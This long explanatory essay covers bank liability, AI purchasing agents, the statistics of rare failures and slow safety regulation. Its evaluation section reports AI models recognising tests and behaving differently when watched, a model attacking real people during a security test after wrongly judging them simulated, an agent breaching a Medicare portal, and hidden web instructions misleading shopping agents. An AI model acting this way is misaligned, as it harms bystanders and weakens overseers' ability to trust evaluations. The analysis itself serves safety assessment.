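The claim about spending seems to rest on one kind of equipment. By 1994, British banks kept PINs in tamper-resistant hardware, while most American banks encrypted them in software. Of at least 1,000 American processing centres, only 300 had bought the hardware by late 1990. But American banks also paid for cameras at cash machines in cities such as New York and Los Angeles, and nobody has totalled the spending in both countries. Anderson's British cases came from people who had hired him in disputes with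 their banks, so they show how things went wrong but not how often. Britain and the United States also differ in many ways besides their rules on proof.

Norway provides a little more support. Its banks also put the burden on the customer, and they had spent millions on smartcards. Thieves around the University of Trondheim then stole cards and took 18,000 kroner from one account, although the cards' limits should have capped withdrawals at 11,000. The bank refunded the extra 7,000 without explanation and refused to refund the rest.

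The cases are better evidence of how a rule changes behaviour than of how much fraud it prevents. Anderson concluded that British banks bought the hardware mainly to point to it in court. The economist Hal Varian's related explanation, given in *Security Economics* (Anderson 2012), is that banks protected from losses grew careless. To measure the effect on fraud, one would want figures from a single country before and after it moved the burden of proof.

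Britain eventually moved the burden of proof to the banks. A banking code did so on paper in the early 1990s, but the banks considered the burden met once they stated that their computers were working and that they knew of no fraud at the time. Anderson called the change cosmetic. The Payment Services Regulations of 2009, which implemented a European directive, went further. A bank must now prove that it authenticated a disputed payment and recorded it correctly, and a record that someone used the card and PIN is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment. Since October 2024, British banks must also refund most people whom fraudsters trick into making a transfer themselves, up to £85,000 a claim.

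Even before these changes, banking law generally required a bank to show that the customer had ordered each payment. But for four decades, British customers had no practical way to hold a bank to that rule when its evidence came from a computer.

### Why the loss should fall on whoever can reduce it

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should generally place a loss on the party who can avoid it most cheaply. Suppose a bank handles a million withdrawals a year, and one in 10,000 wrongly costs a customer £100, for a total loss of £10,000. A yearly software review would cost £3,000 and halve the errors. The bank will buy the review if it refunds customers, because it would save £5,000 in refunds, but not if customers bear the loss. A customer who makes 50 withdrawals a year loses 50 pence on average and cannot inspect the software.

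British bankers objected that automatic refunds would bring a huge number of false claims. American experience did not support this, at least at the time. False claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, according to an estimate that Anderson cites.

The risk of defensive behaviour is harder to dismiss. A company that fears paying may spend money on gathering evidence for court instead of on reducing errors, as Anderson thinks British banks did with their hardware. It may also withdraw a useful service, or ask for so many confirmations that customers stop reading them.

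Liability also works poorly on a defendant who cannot pay. Suppose a company with $10 million in assets sells a product that has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $100,000 a year. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance can narrow the gap if insurers will cover the whole amount. When many people could die, payment afterwards is a poor substitute for checks beforehand, and there may be no defendant rich enough to pay.

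### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) imagines a family that asks an agent to plan a holiday for $5,000. The agent books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's own agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The merchants deliver what the agent ordered, and the agent had permission to pay.

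The rules for cash machines protect people from payments they did not authorise, so they do not help much when an AI agent goes beyond what its user wanted. Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide from June 2026, explains how American law treats such cases.

| How the agent pays | Main rules | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or personal bank account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act, Regulation E | The payment counts as authorised, because the user gave the agent access |
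| Credit card | Truth in Lending Act, Regulation Z | Probably authorised, but the user can dispute goods they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss |
| Wire transfer or business payment | Uniform Commercial Code, Article 4A | Generally binding on the customer if the bank followed an agreed, reasonable security procedure in good faith |

The first row depends on how Regulation E defines an "unauthorized" payment. In the eCFR text, a payment is not unauthorized if the consumer gave the card or code to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Congress and the regulators had people in mind, such as a relative who borrows a card and takes too much.

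Fraud complicates this. According to CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, someone tricked into revealing account details has not "furnished" them, and the bank remains responsible. But a criminal can also trick the agent with instructions hidden on a web page. In that case, the user gave the agent access willingly, and only the agent was deceived. A court might look to a 1981 New York case that Counsel Stack reproduces. A stranger pretending to test a cash machine borrowed a customer's card and took $400. The customer had handed over the card but not the PIN, which the thief had apparently watched him enter, and the court made Citibank repay him.

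The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, allows two programs to form a binding contract even if no person has read the terms. A human agent who exceeds their instructions may have to compensate the person they work for. But software owns nothing and cannot be sued, so the user has to claim against the company that provides it, usually under terms the company wrote.

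### What card networks and courts have decided

On November 13, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user sees the items, the total and the card, and approves each purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* adds that each approval creates a record of what the user authorised, and that OpenAI expects people to eventually delegate purchases entirely, within limits they set. Requiring approval for every purchase settles most disputes about whether the user authorised it, usually against the user. It also relies on users reading what they approve, and people supervising coding agents often don't.

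Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match them and keep records. According to Mondaq's guide, a company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network but can still face claims from its users.

American Express has gone furthest. In April 2026 it announced what it called an industry-first commitment to cover mistakes by registered agents. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* limits the planned cover to purchases that deviate from an instruction the cardholder has authenticated, and requires the cardholder to try to return the goods first. Claims may fail if the instruction was subjective, such as a request for the "best" hotel. In Wagman's example, the flights would probably qualify if the instruction included the dates, but the hotel would qualify only if the family had specified a distance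 from the beach.

Other companies have responded by keeping agents out. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Amazon, Delta and United do not allow agents to make purchases. Banks may also refuse to let customers use their cards with agents.

Courts have given only indirect guidance on who bears the loss when software misspends its own user's money. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California accepted in 2024 that a company whose software screens job applicants might be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let the age discrimination claims proceed as a collective action.

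Wagman, writing in November 2026, found no rule for dividing the loss from an AI agent's error among the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the shopping platform and the payment company. She proposes deciding in advance who pays, based on who could prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Card companies took a similar approach when they introduced chips: whichever party had not adopted the chip bore certain losses from counterfeit cards. At a banking conference that month, an enforcement lawyer from New York said that AI providers should pay when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026).

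The provider seems the right party to bear the loss when a model misreads a clear instruction. Like a bank with its cash machines, it can see errors across many customers and correct them all at once. The case for holding the provider responsible is weaker when the user was vague or a merchant's agent was deceptive. Telling these cases apart requires good records, and Mondaq's *Who Said 'Buy'?* predicts that disputes will depend on who can prove what the user authorised.

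Google's payment protocol uses cryptographic signatures to record what a user asked for and approved. A signature can prove that the user asked for a beach hotel, but not that the agent chose sensibly. The provider may also hold the only log of how the agent chose. In another of Anderson's cases, a bank insisted that only the victim's own card and PIN could have made a withdrawal. It then refused to disclose its security manuals and audit reports, and the woman accused of the theft was acquitted. Anderson concluded that anyone who designs a system to provide evidence should expect a hostile expert to examine it. An AI provider that wants courts to believe its logs will need to let the user's expert examine its system.

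### The two European directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output, a link that claimants would otherwise struggle to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

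The revised Product Liability Directive survived and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not prove that the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. Makers remain responsible for defects introduced by updates they control. The directive exempts free open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

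These presumptions partly solve the problem Munden faced, since a claimant no longer has to find the exact fault in a machine that only its maker can inspect. But people can claim compensation under the directive only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data they do not use professionally. It does not cover purely financial loss. A European family whose agent booked the wrong weekend would still have to rely on its contract with the provider, consumer law and any protection from its card.

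## Why evidence of safety builds up slowly

Liability rules settle who pays after a machine fails, but people deciding whether to rely on one want to know beforehand how often it will fail. They can soon estimate the rate of minor failures by counting them, but for rare and serious failures they need a very long record of trouble-free use.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, regardless of what happened the time before. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below p, an assessor needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate p would produce it no more than 5 per cent of the time:

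(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05, the assessor needs:

n ≈ 3 ÷ p

By the statistical rule of three, if a failure never occurs in n independent trials, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below about 3/n. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that manage computer networks, uses this rule to plan its tests. Showing that an agent does damage in fewer than 1 per cent of runs requires a few hundred runs without damage in each setting.

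If the system fails once, the assessor has to allow for the chance that a system failing at rate p would have failed at most once. This raises the requirement to about 4.7 ÷ p, and each further failure raises it again.

| Failures seen | Uses needed | To show fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | To show fewer than one failure in 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ p | 275 million miles | 300,000 tasks |
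| 1 | 4.7 ÷ p | 435 million miles | 474,000 tasks |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ p | 578 million miles | 630,000 tasks |
| 3 | 7.8 ÷ p | 711 million miles | 775,000 tasks |

By this rule, the Massachusetts rail passenger with 36,500 safe journeys could conclude only that the risk of injury was below about 1 in 12,000 per journey, although the actual risk was hundreds of times lower.

### How far a car must drive

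Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) calculated that 100 cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. At the time, the most experienced developer had logged about 1.3 million miles, according to GlobalSpec.

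Showing that the cars are better than human drivers takes even longer if the difference is small. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports RAND's estimate that the same 100 cars would need 225 years, or about 5 billion miles, to demonstrate a death rate 20 per cent lower. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

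The human death rate that a fleet must match has changed a little since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, a fleet would need only 214 million miles without a death, because the human record would be worse.

### What driverless cars had shown by 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. The company compares their crashes with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, calculated from Waymo's published rates and differences.

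| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Death | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |

Three serious crashes can support a conclusion because the human figure for the same distance is 58. By the table of failures above, a fleet with three such crashes could plausibly have a long-run average of up to 7.8 over that distance, which would still be 87 per cent below the human figure.

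Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles to detect a statistically significant difference. If none of the three serious crashes was fatal, the fleet has almost reached RAND's target of 275 million miles. One fatal crash would raise the target to 435 million. Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week when it published its 170-million-mile results, so it could cover the extra 160 million miles in less than a year. Even then, the national death rate would be a poor benchmark, since it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

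Critics have also questioned the human baseline because it includes people who drive drunk or in old cars without modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles that tested the effect of old cars. Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than all drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

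Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. It makes no such adjustment for serious injuries.

Other objections concern where the cars drive. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts note the fleet drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance. The cities in the comparison also get little snow. These are good reasons not to apply the figures to snowy mountain roads, but they don't undermine the comparison on the streets where the cars drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares types of crash across all companies that report to the federal regulator. Its results agree in direction with Waymo's, but it doesn't use mileage, so it can't measure crash rates.

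The evidence on injuries is therefore strong, and the evidence on deaths is still incomplete after more than a quarter of a billion miles.

### When the model changes before the evidence arrives

Suppose a company wants to show that its AI agent causes a severe failure in fewer than one task in 100,000. It needs 300,000 tasks without a severe failure, which takes 300 days at 1,000 tasks a day. If the developer replaces the model every two months, each version completes only about 60,000 tasks, enough to show a failure rate below one in 20,000. The evidence for the stricter claim therefore always includes tasks completed by older versions.

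Two months is not an unusually short interval. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, Mowshowitz had already worked through very similar safety documents for three other recent Anthropic models, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

A large developer handles far more than 1,000 tasks a day and could reach 300,000 quickly. But a task counts as clean only if someone would have noticed a failure. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. If reviewers notice half of all failures, a developer needs 600,000 apparently clean tasks, and it needs 2.2 million if they notice only 13.6 per cent, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands. The tasks must also differ from one another, since 300,000 copies of the same request would reveal little more than a few copies would.

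A developer can shorten the wait by counting evidence from earlier versions. Suppose four earlier versions and the current one each completed 60,000 clean tasks. With full credit for the old tasks, the developer reaches the 300,000 it needs. With half credit, it has the equivalent of 180,000 and can claim a rate below 1 in 60,000. Giving full credit means assuming that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones. A developer that gives half credit is judging how far to trust that assumption, and it can't check that judgement from the clean record alone.

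Waymo makes a similar assumption when it pools miles from all its software versions, although most of those miles are recent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses experience with earlier models as one argument that its newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their aims. The argument's main weakness, which the report acknowledges, is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mythos 5.2 was released in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic wrote the model's alignment risk update as a "delta", or a list of changes from the previous assessment, and that METR had tested an early version instead of the one released.

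Developers can most reasonably apply safety evidence from an old version to a new one when the change is small and they can run both versions on the same tasks. This comparison will soon show whether the new version makes frequent minor errors more often, but it won't reveal a change in the rate of a one-in-100,000 failure unless that change is huge.

### What a clean test shows

Testing before release can run day and night without putting customers at risk, but showing that failures are rare still takes just as much evidence, and the tests may not resemble real use.

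Developers usually fix the failures that testing reveals, which leaves the kinds they have not yet seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to decide when to stop testing. The method builds on a 1953 estimate by the statistician I. J. Good. If 10,000 tests turned up five kinds of failure exactly once each, the chance that the next test will reveal a new kind is about 5 in 10,000. The new method uses such counts to calculate an upper limit on that chance, which stays valid however often the developer checks it. An ordinary limit becomes unreliable with repeated checking, because a developer who checks often enough will eventually stop when the limit is too low by chance.

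The basic method assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real tasks. Although Li and Hays's team can correct for known differences between the two, a developer cannot do this for uses it did not foresee.

In tests of dangerous abilities, agents rarely complete the whole task, so evaluators divide it into stages and start the agent at the beginning of each. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, consider an agent that has failed ten times at each of a task's four stages. If every failure in real use sends it back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts while its chance of finishing the task stayed below 1 per cent. If it keeps its progress, it could make only 10. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass any stage in real use than in the test, which evaluators cannot check from the test.

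Developers' published results often leave out the information a reader would need to estimate the true failure rate, even roughly. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined reports of zero or nearly zero failures. OpenAI's figure came from repeated runs of one task, while Anthropic's came from a set of tasks with 30 attempts at each. A "0%" reported without the number of trials may be a rounded figure. If it means no failures in 50 trials, the true rate could be as high as 6 per cent.

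### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a boiler, an AI model may behave differently when an inspector is watching. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in one test before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 per cent of cases.

Models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three main American developers did better than its predecessors.

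It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise did. It also cites an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test. In Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2, investigators linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic said little about whether the awareness made those choices safer or less safe.

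Suppose, as a worst case, that a model recognises 96 per cent of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it does. If it passes 300,000 tests without a failure, only 12,000 of them show how it behaves when it believes the task is real. That is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 4,000, instead of 1 in 100,000. AISI's finding does not show that the problem is this bad, because a model that considers whether it is in a test may decide that it isn't, or behave the same either way.

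Models also mistake real situations for simulated ones. During a security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated.

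### Ways round the limit

Counting less severe events produces evidence much sooner. Peter Bishop, a British software safety specialist, replied to the RAND report that the number of crashes might matter more than the number of deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, estimated that driving 100 cars 10,000 miles each could show within a year that they crashed no more often than human drivers. The same would follow for deaths only if driverless crashes were no more likely to kill than crashes by human drivers. Bishop noted that the cars would still have seat belts and airbags, which is a good reason to expect this. An AI developer can likewise count near misses, such as attempts to get round access controls, but nobody yet knows how many of these to expect for each serious failure.

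An assessor can also test parts of a system separately. If a dangerous action has to get past two safeguards, and each misses one in 1,000, then together they should miss one in a million. Testing each safeguard takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, while testing the pair as a unit would take 3 million. But the one-in-a-million figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini found clear evidence that using several different versions of a program makes a system more reliable, but no agreement on how much.

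Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows how the assumption that two checks fail independently can be wrong. The automated check missed 116 commands. If the human testers' lapses had been unrelated to the software's, they would have caught about 16 of those, based on their overall rate of refusal, but they caught six. The commands that got past the software were apparently harder for people to spot too.

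*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a design that needs less evidence. It pairs a complicated main system with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. The assessor can multiply the main system's failure rate by the probability that the backup has any fault. A sandbox that blocks network access is a better candidate for the backup than a second AI model.

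Releasing a system in stages limits the harm while evidence accumulates. After 1,000 tasks without a failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 1 in 333, so another 1,000 tasks should cause fewer than three failures on average. Waymo begins driverless service in a new city with its own employees as passengers, and at first puts a specialist in each new type of vehicle. This approach assumes that the next stage will resemble the last and that people can tolerate a few failures, so it is unsuitable where a failure would be irreversible.

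Waiting for more evidence also has drawbacks. Kalra pointed out that 10,000 cars could drive as far in six weeks as 100 cars could in 12 years, and that safety standards strict enough to prevent wide use would also prevent the best test of the cars' safety. By Waymo's figures, a regulator who had demanded proof of the effect on deaths before allowing any driverless service would have blocked one that avoided about 840 injury crashes.

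The remaining option is to rely on what engineers know about a design. Littlewood and Strigini examined how far this could go in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that the paper was prompted by requirements that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single machine. The 1993 paper showed that someone with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of seeing it run for another 1,000. To justify confidence in the billion-hour figure after a test of feasible length, an assessor would have to be nearly that confident before starting.

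Good engineering practice and knowledge of the program's structure add to the evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini argued that even together they provided far too little for complex software. Regulators sometimes had to decide anyway. *Design for validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depended on software to fly, although the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify that software.

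Prior knowledge is more useful when the design follows well-understood physics. French engineers could calculate the stress in a boiler plate without bursting thousands of boilers, but developers have no comparable formula for how an AI model will behave. Anthropic's *Risk Report* instead combines four arguments about severe hidden faults: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and its tests of them. It rates such faults as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each argument alone and "very unlikely" on all four together. As with the two safeguards, combining the arguments helps more if they are independent, and models that recognise tests could weaken both the argument from earlier models and the argument from current tests.

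## Why rules, standards and trained inspectors take years

Evidence about rare failures builds up slowly, and governments often need many more years to act on it. Once people recognise a problem, they have to agree on a remedy, and legislators have to pass a law. Experts then write technical standards that engineers can follow, and a regulator hires and trains people to check the work. Finally, owners modify machines already in use to meet the standards.

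The table shows how unevenly these stages can divide the time.

| Measure | Clock starts | Time until a binding rule | Time from the rule until it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic pauses in trading when a share price jumps | US "flash crash", May 2010 | 35 days | 1 day for the first shares |
| Consolidated Audit Trail, a record of orders across US stock markets | The same crash | 2 years 2 months | 12 years |
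| Positive train control, automatic braking on US railways | Collision at Darien, August 1969 | 39 years | 12 years |
| EU duties for high-risk AI systems | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | 3 years 2 months | At least 3 years 6 months under the present timetable |

### How long a workplace safety standard takes

In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, measured how long the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took to develop the 58 significant standards it issued between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. The average was 93 months, about 54 of them before OSHA published a proposal and 39 between the proposal and the final rule. According to Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012), the auditors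 found that the Environmental Protection Agency took about two-thirds as long as OSHA to approve a rule, and the Transportation Department at most half as long. That would be roughly five years and under four years, respectively.

Officials and outside experts gave GAO three main reasons why OSHA standards take years. First, Congress and successive presidents have added procedural steps since 1980. If a standard would weigh heavily on small businesses, for example, OSHA has to consult a panel of them, which adds about eight months. Second, courts examine OSHA's evidence more strictly than that of most agencies. OSHA must show that a standard is technically and economically feasible in every industry it affects, and its researchers can usually visit only workplaces whose owners let them in. Third, OSHA's priorities change. Its politically appointed heads stay about three years, less than half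 the time an average standard takes.

In the late 1990s OSHA assigned nearly 50 full-time staff to a standard for injuries from repetitive or awkward work. It usually assigns five to a new standard. OSHA delayed other standards while it worked on this one. It issued the final rule a year after proposing it, but Congress then cancelled the rule.

In 1989 OSHA issued the quickest of the 58 standards, a single rule that set or updated exposure limits for more than 400 airborne substances. A federal court struck it down in 1992 because the agency had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at the existing limit. Officials told GAO that the decision discouraged them from combining standards again, so the failure of this quick rule contributed to the slowness of later ones.

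Deadlines seem to speed up the process. Congress or a court set a timetable for nine of the standards, and those took 55 months on average, which implies about 100 months for the other 49. The deadlines may not explain the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual steps for at least three of the nine, and may have chosen hazards that researchers already understood well.

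OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual procedure, but must replace it with a permanent one within six months. It issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or overturned all or part of five. In 1983 OSHA estimated that six months of a stricter asbestos limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. A court found the estimate too uncertain to justify an emergency standard, and by 2012 OSHA had not issued another.

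This delay lets employers put off the expense of complying while workers bear the risk. OSHA spent nearly 13 years on a rule that makes employers lock machinery off while someone cleans or repairs it. It later credited the rule with a 55 per cent fall in deaths from machinery at ten steel companies. That is the agency's own estimate for a few firms, but it suggests that an earlier rule would have saved lives.

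### Two remedies for the flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly recovered, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). On June 10 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved rules requiring every exchange to automatically pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Washington Examiner's *SEC puts in new ‘circuit breaker’ rules* (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange planned to start with five companies the next day and add the rest within a week.

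The exchanges had proposed the pauses themselves, and needed only the prices they already published. They also had an older rule for halting the whole market, although the fall on May 6 did not trigger it. The pauses began as a six-month trial limited to S&P 500 companies (SEC, 2010), so nobody had to settle the ideal threshold first. By September, according to a later SEC announcement (2010), the trial was expanding to Russell 1000 companies and some funds. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement that blocks trades outside a price band.

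A pause limits the damage from a crash, but to explain the crash, investigators have to follow orders from one exchange to another. In 2010 this was slow and prone to error because, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, different sets of data often had no field in common, such as a shared code for the same order. On May 26, 2010, only 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of every order in American shares and options. It had probably begun work on so large a proposal before the crash.

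The rule it adopted in July 2012 required a code for every customer and timestamps to the millisecond or finer. Exchanges and brokers also had to synchronise their clocks, as the Western Railroad had done with its watches. But the SEC left the design to the exchanges and to FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, and told them to write a joint plan. According to the timeline in the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the exchanges and FINRA submitted a plan in September 2014 and replaced it completely the next February, and the SEC approved the new one in November 2016. In January 2017 they chose a contractor to build the system, and in February 2019 they replaced that contractor with FINRA. They reported that the audit trail was complete on July 15, 2024. Agreeing on a design took four years and four months, and building the system took nearly eight years more.

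The competing exchanges had to work together to design a system that regulators would use to police them and their members, so they had little reason to hurry. The job also grew. The 2016 plan included a forecast of about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. In 2016 the SEC estimated running costs at $55.8 million a year. The 2025 budget was over $248 million, though cuts have since reduced it to about $156 million.

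No one had settled who should pay, either, or how much the government should know about investors. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) describes how a federal appeals court threw out the formula for sharing the cost in July 2025. The SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, told the exchanges that August that staff would draft a rule to rescind the 2012 rule and bring the system under the SEC. He does not expect the transition to finish before late 2027.

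### Automatic braking on American railways

Positive train control slows or stops a train whose driver misses a red signal, goes too fast or heads through a switch set the wrong way. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) dates the National Transportation Safety Board's first recommendation to 1970. Other accounts often give 1969, the year a collision at Darien, Connecticut, killed four people. The 1970 recommendation asked only for a study of whether some form of automatic control was feasible where passenger trains have to meet. In 1997 the board asked regulators to require a system on all lines that carry passenger trains.

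On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Investigators believe the driver was texting. Congress passed a law requiring positive train control, and the president signed it 34 days after the collision. Congress could act that quickly because it had been considering a bill since 2007, partly in response to an earlier crash that released chlorine gas and killed nine people.

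In the half-century after the 1969 train collision at Darien, the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that positive train control could have prevented (NTSB, 2021). Almost 300 people died in these accidents, according to the NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak* (2019). Transport Topics reports that the system was working on all 57,536 required miles of route by December 29, 2020.

Immature technology explains little of the 39-year wait for the law. In 1922 the federal government ordered 49 railroads to install simpler devices that braked a train when its driver ignored a signal. In the 1980s the industry developed radio-based systems that worked, but only on lines with signals, and about 40 per cent of the North American network has no signals. A columnist in Railway Age (2020) recalls that one of these systems, ARES, never came into general use, for reasons unrelated to its reliability or safety.

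Cost explains much more of the delay. In 2009 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), the safety regulator, estimated that positive train control would cost more than $10 billion to install and $850 million a year to maintain. It expected safety benefits of $90 million a year, about a ninth of the maintenance cost. Most people who die on American railways are trespassers or people in vehicles at level crossings, whom the system does not protect. Passengers accounted for 75 of the 7,695 deaths over ten years.

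On these figures, the FRA had a defensible reason for refusing to require the system before 2008. C. Wright Mills's complaint about cultural lag applies here, because calling the law 39 years late assumes that the country should have bought the system in 1969. But averages from past accidents may understate the risk of a rare disaster, such as a large chlorine leak in a city.

The technology became the main obstacle after 2008, when Congress gave railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015) describes more than 20 major components, many of them new, that had to work together. Only two companies made the central servers, and one small railroad found thousands of defects in testing. Railroads also run trains on each other's tracks, so one company's locomotives had to work with another's equipment. A large freight railroad had to check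 this for 260 other operators. By 2015, the industry had finished 27 of the 34 technical standards for making railroads' systems compatible.

GAO's interviews with railroads provide some evidence that the new technology contributed to delays. Five of the railroads expected to finish their own tracks on time, and four of those five were not using the system that the largest freight railroads were still developing. Most of the other railroads interviewed expected to be one to five years late.

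The system sends messages by radio, so railroads had to acquire frequencies, which were scarce in large cities. It is hard to say how much time this added, because the railroads were also testing software in those years, but Congress treated it as a separate problem. When it moved the deadline to the end of 2018, it offered up to two more years only to railroads that had already acquired their frequencies and installed the equipment.

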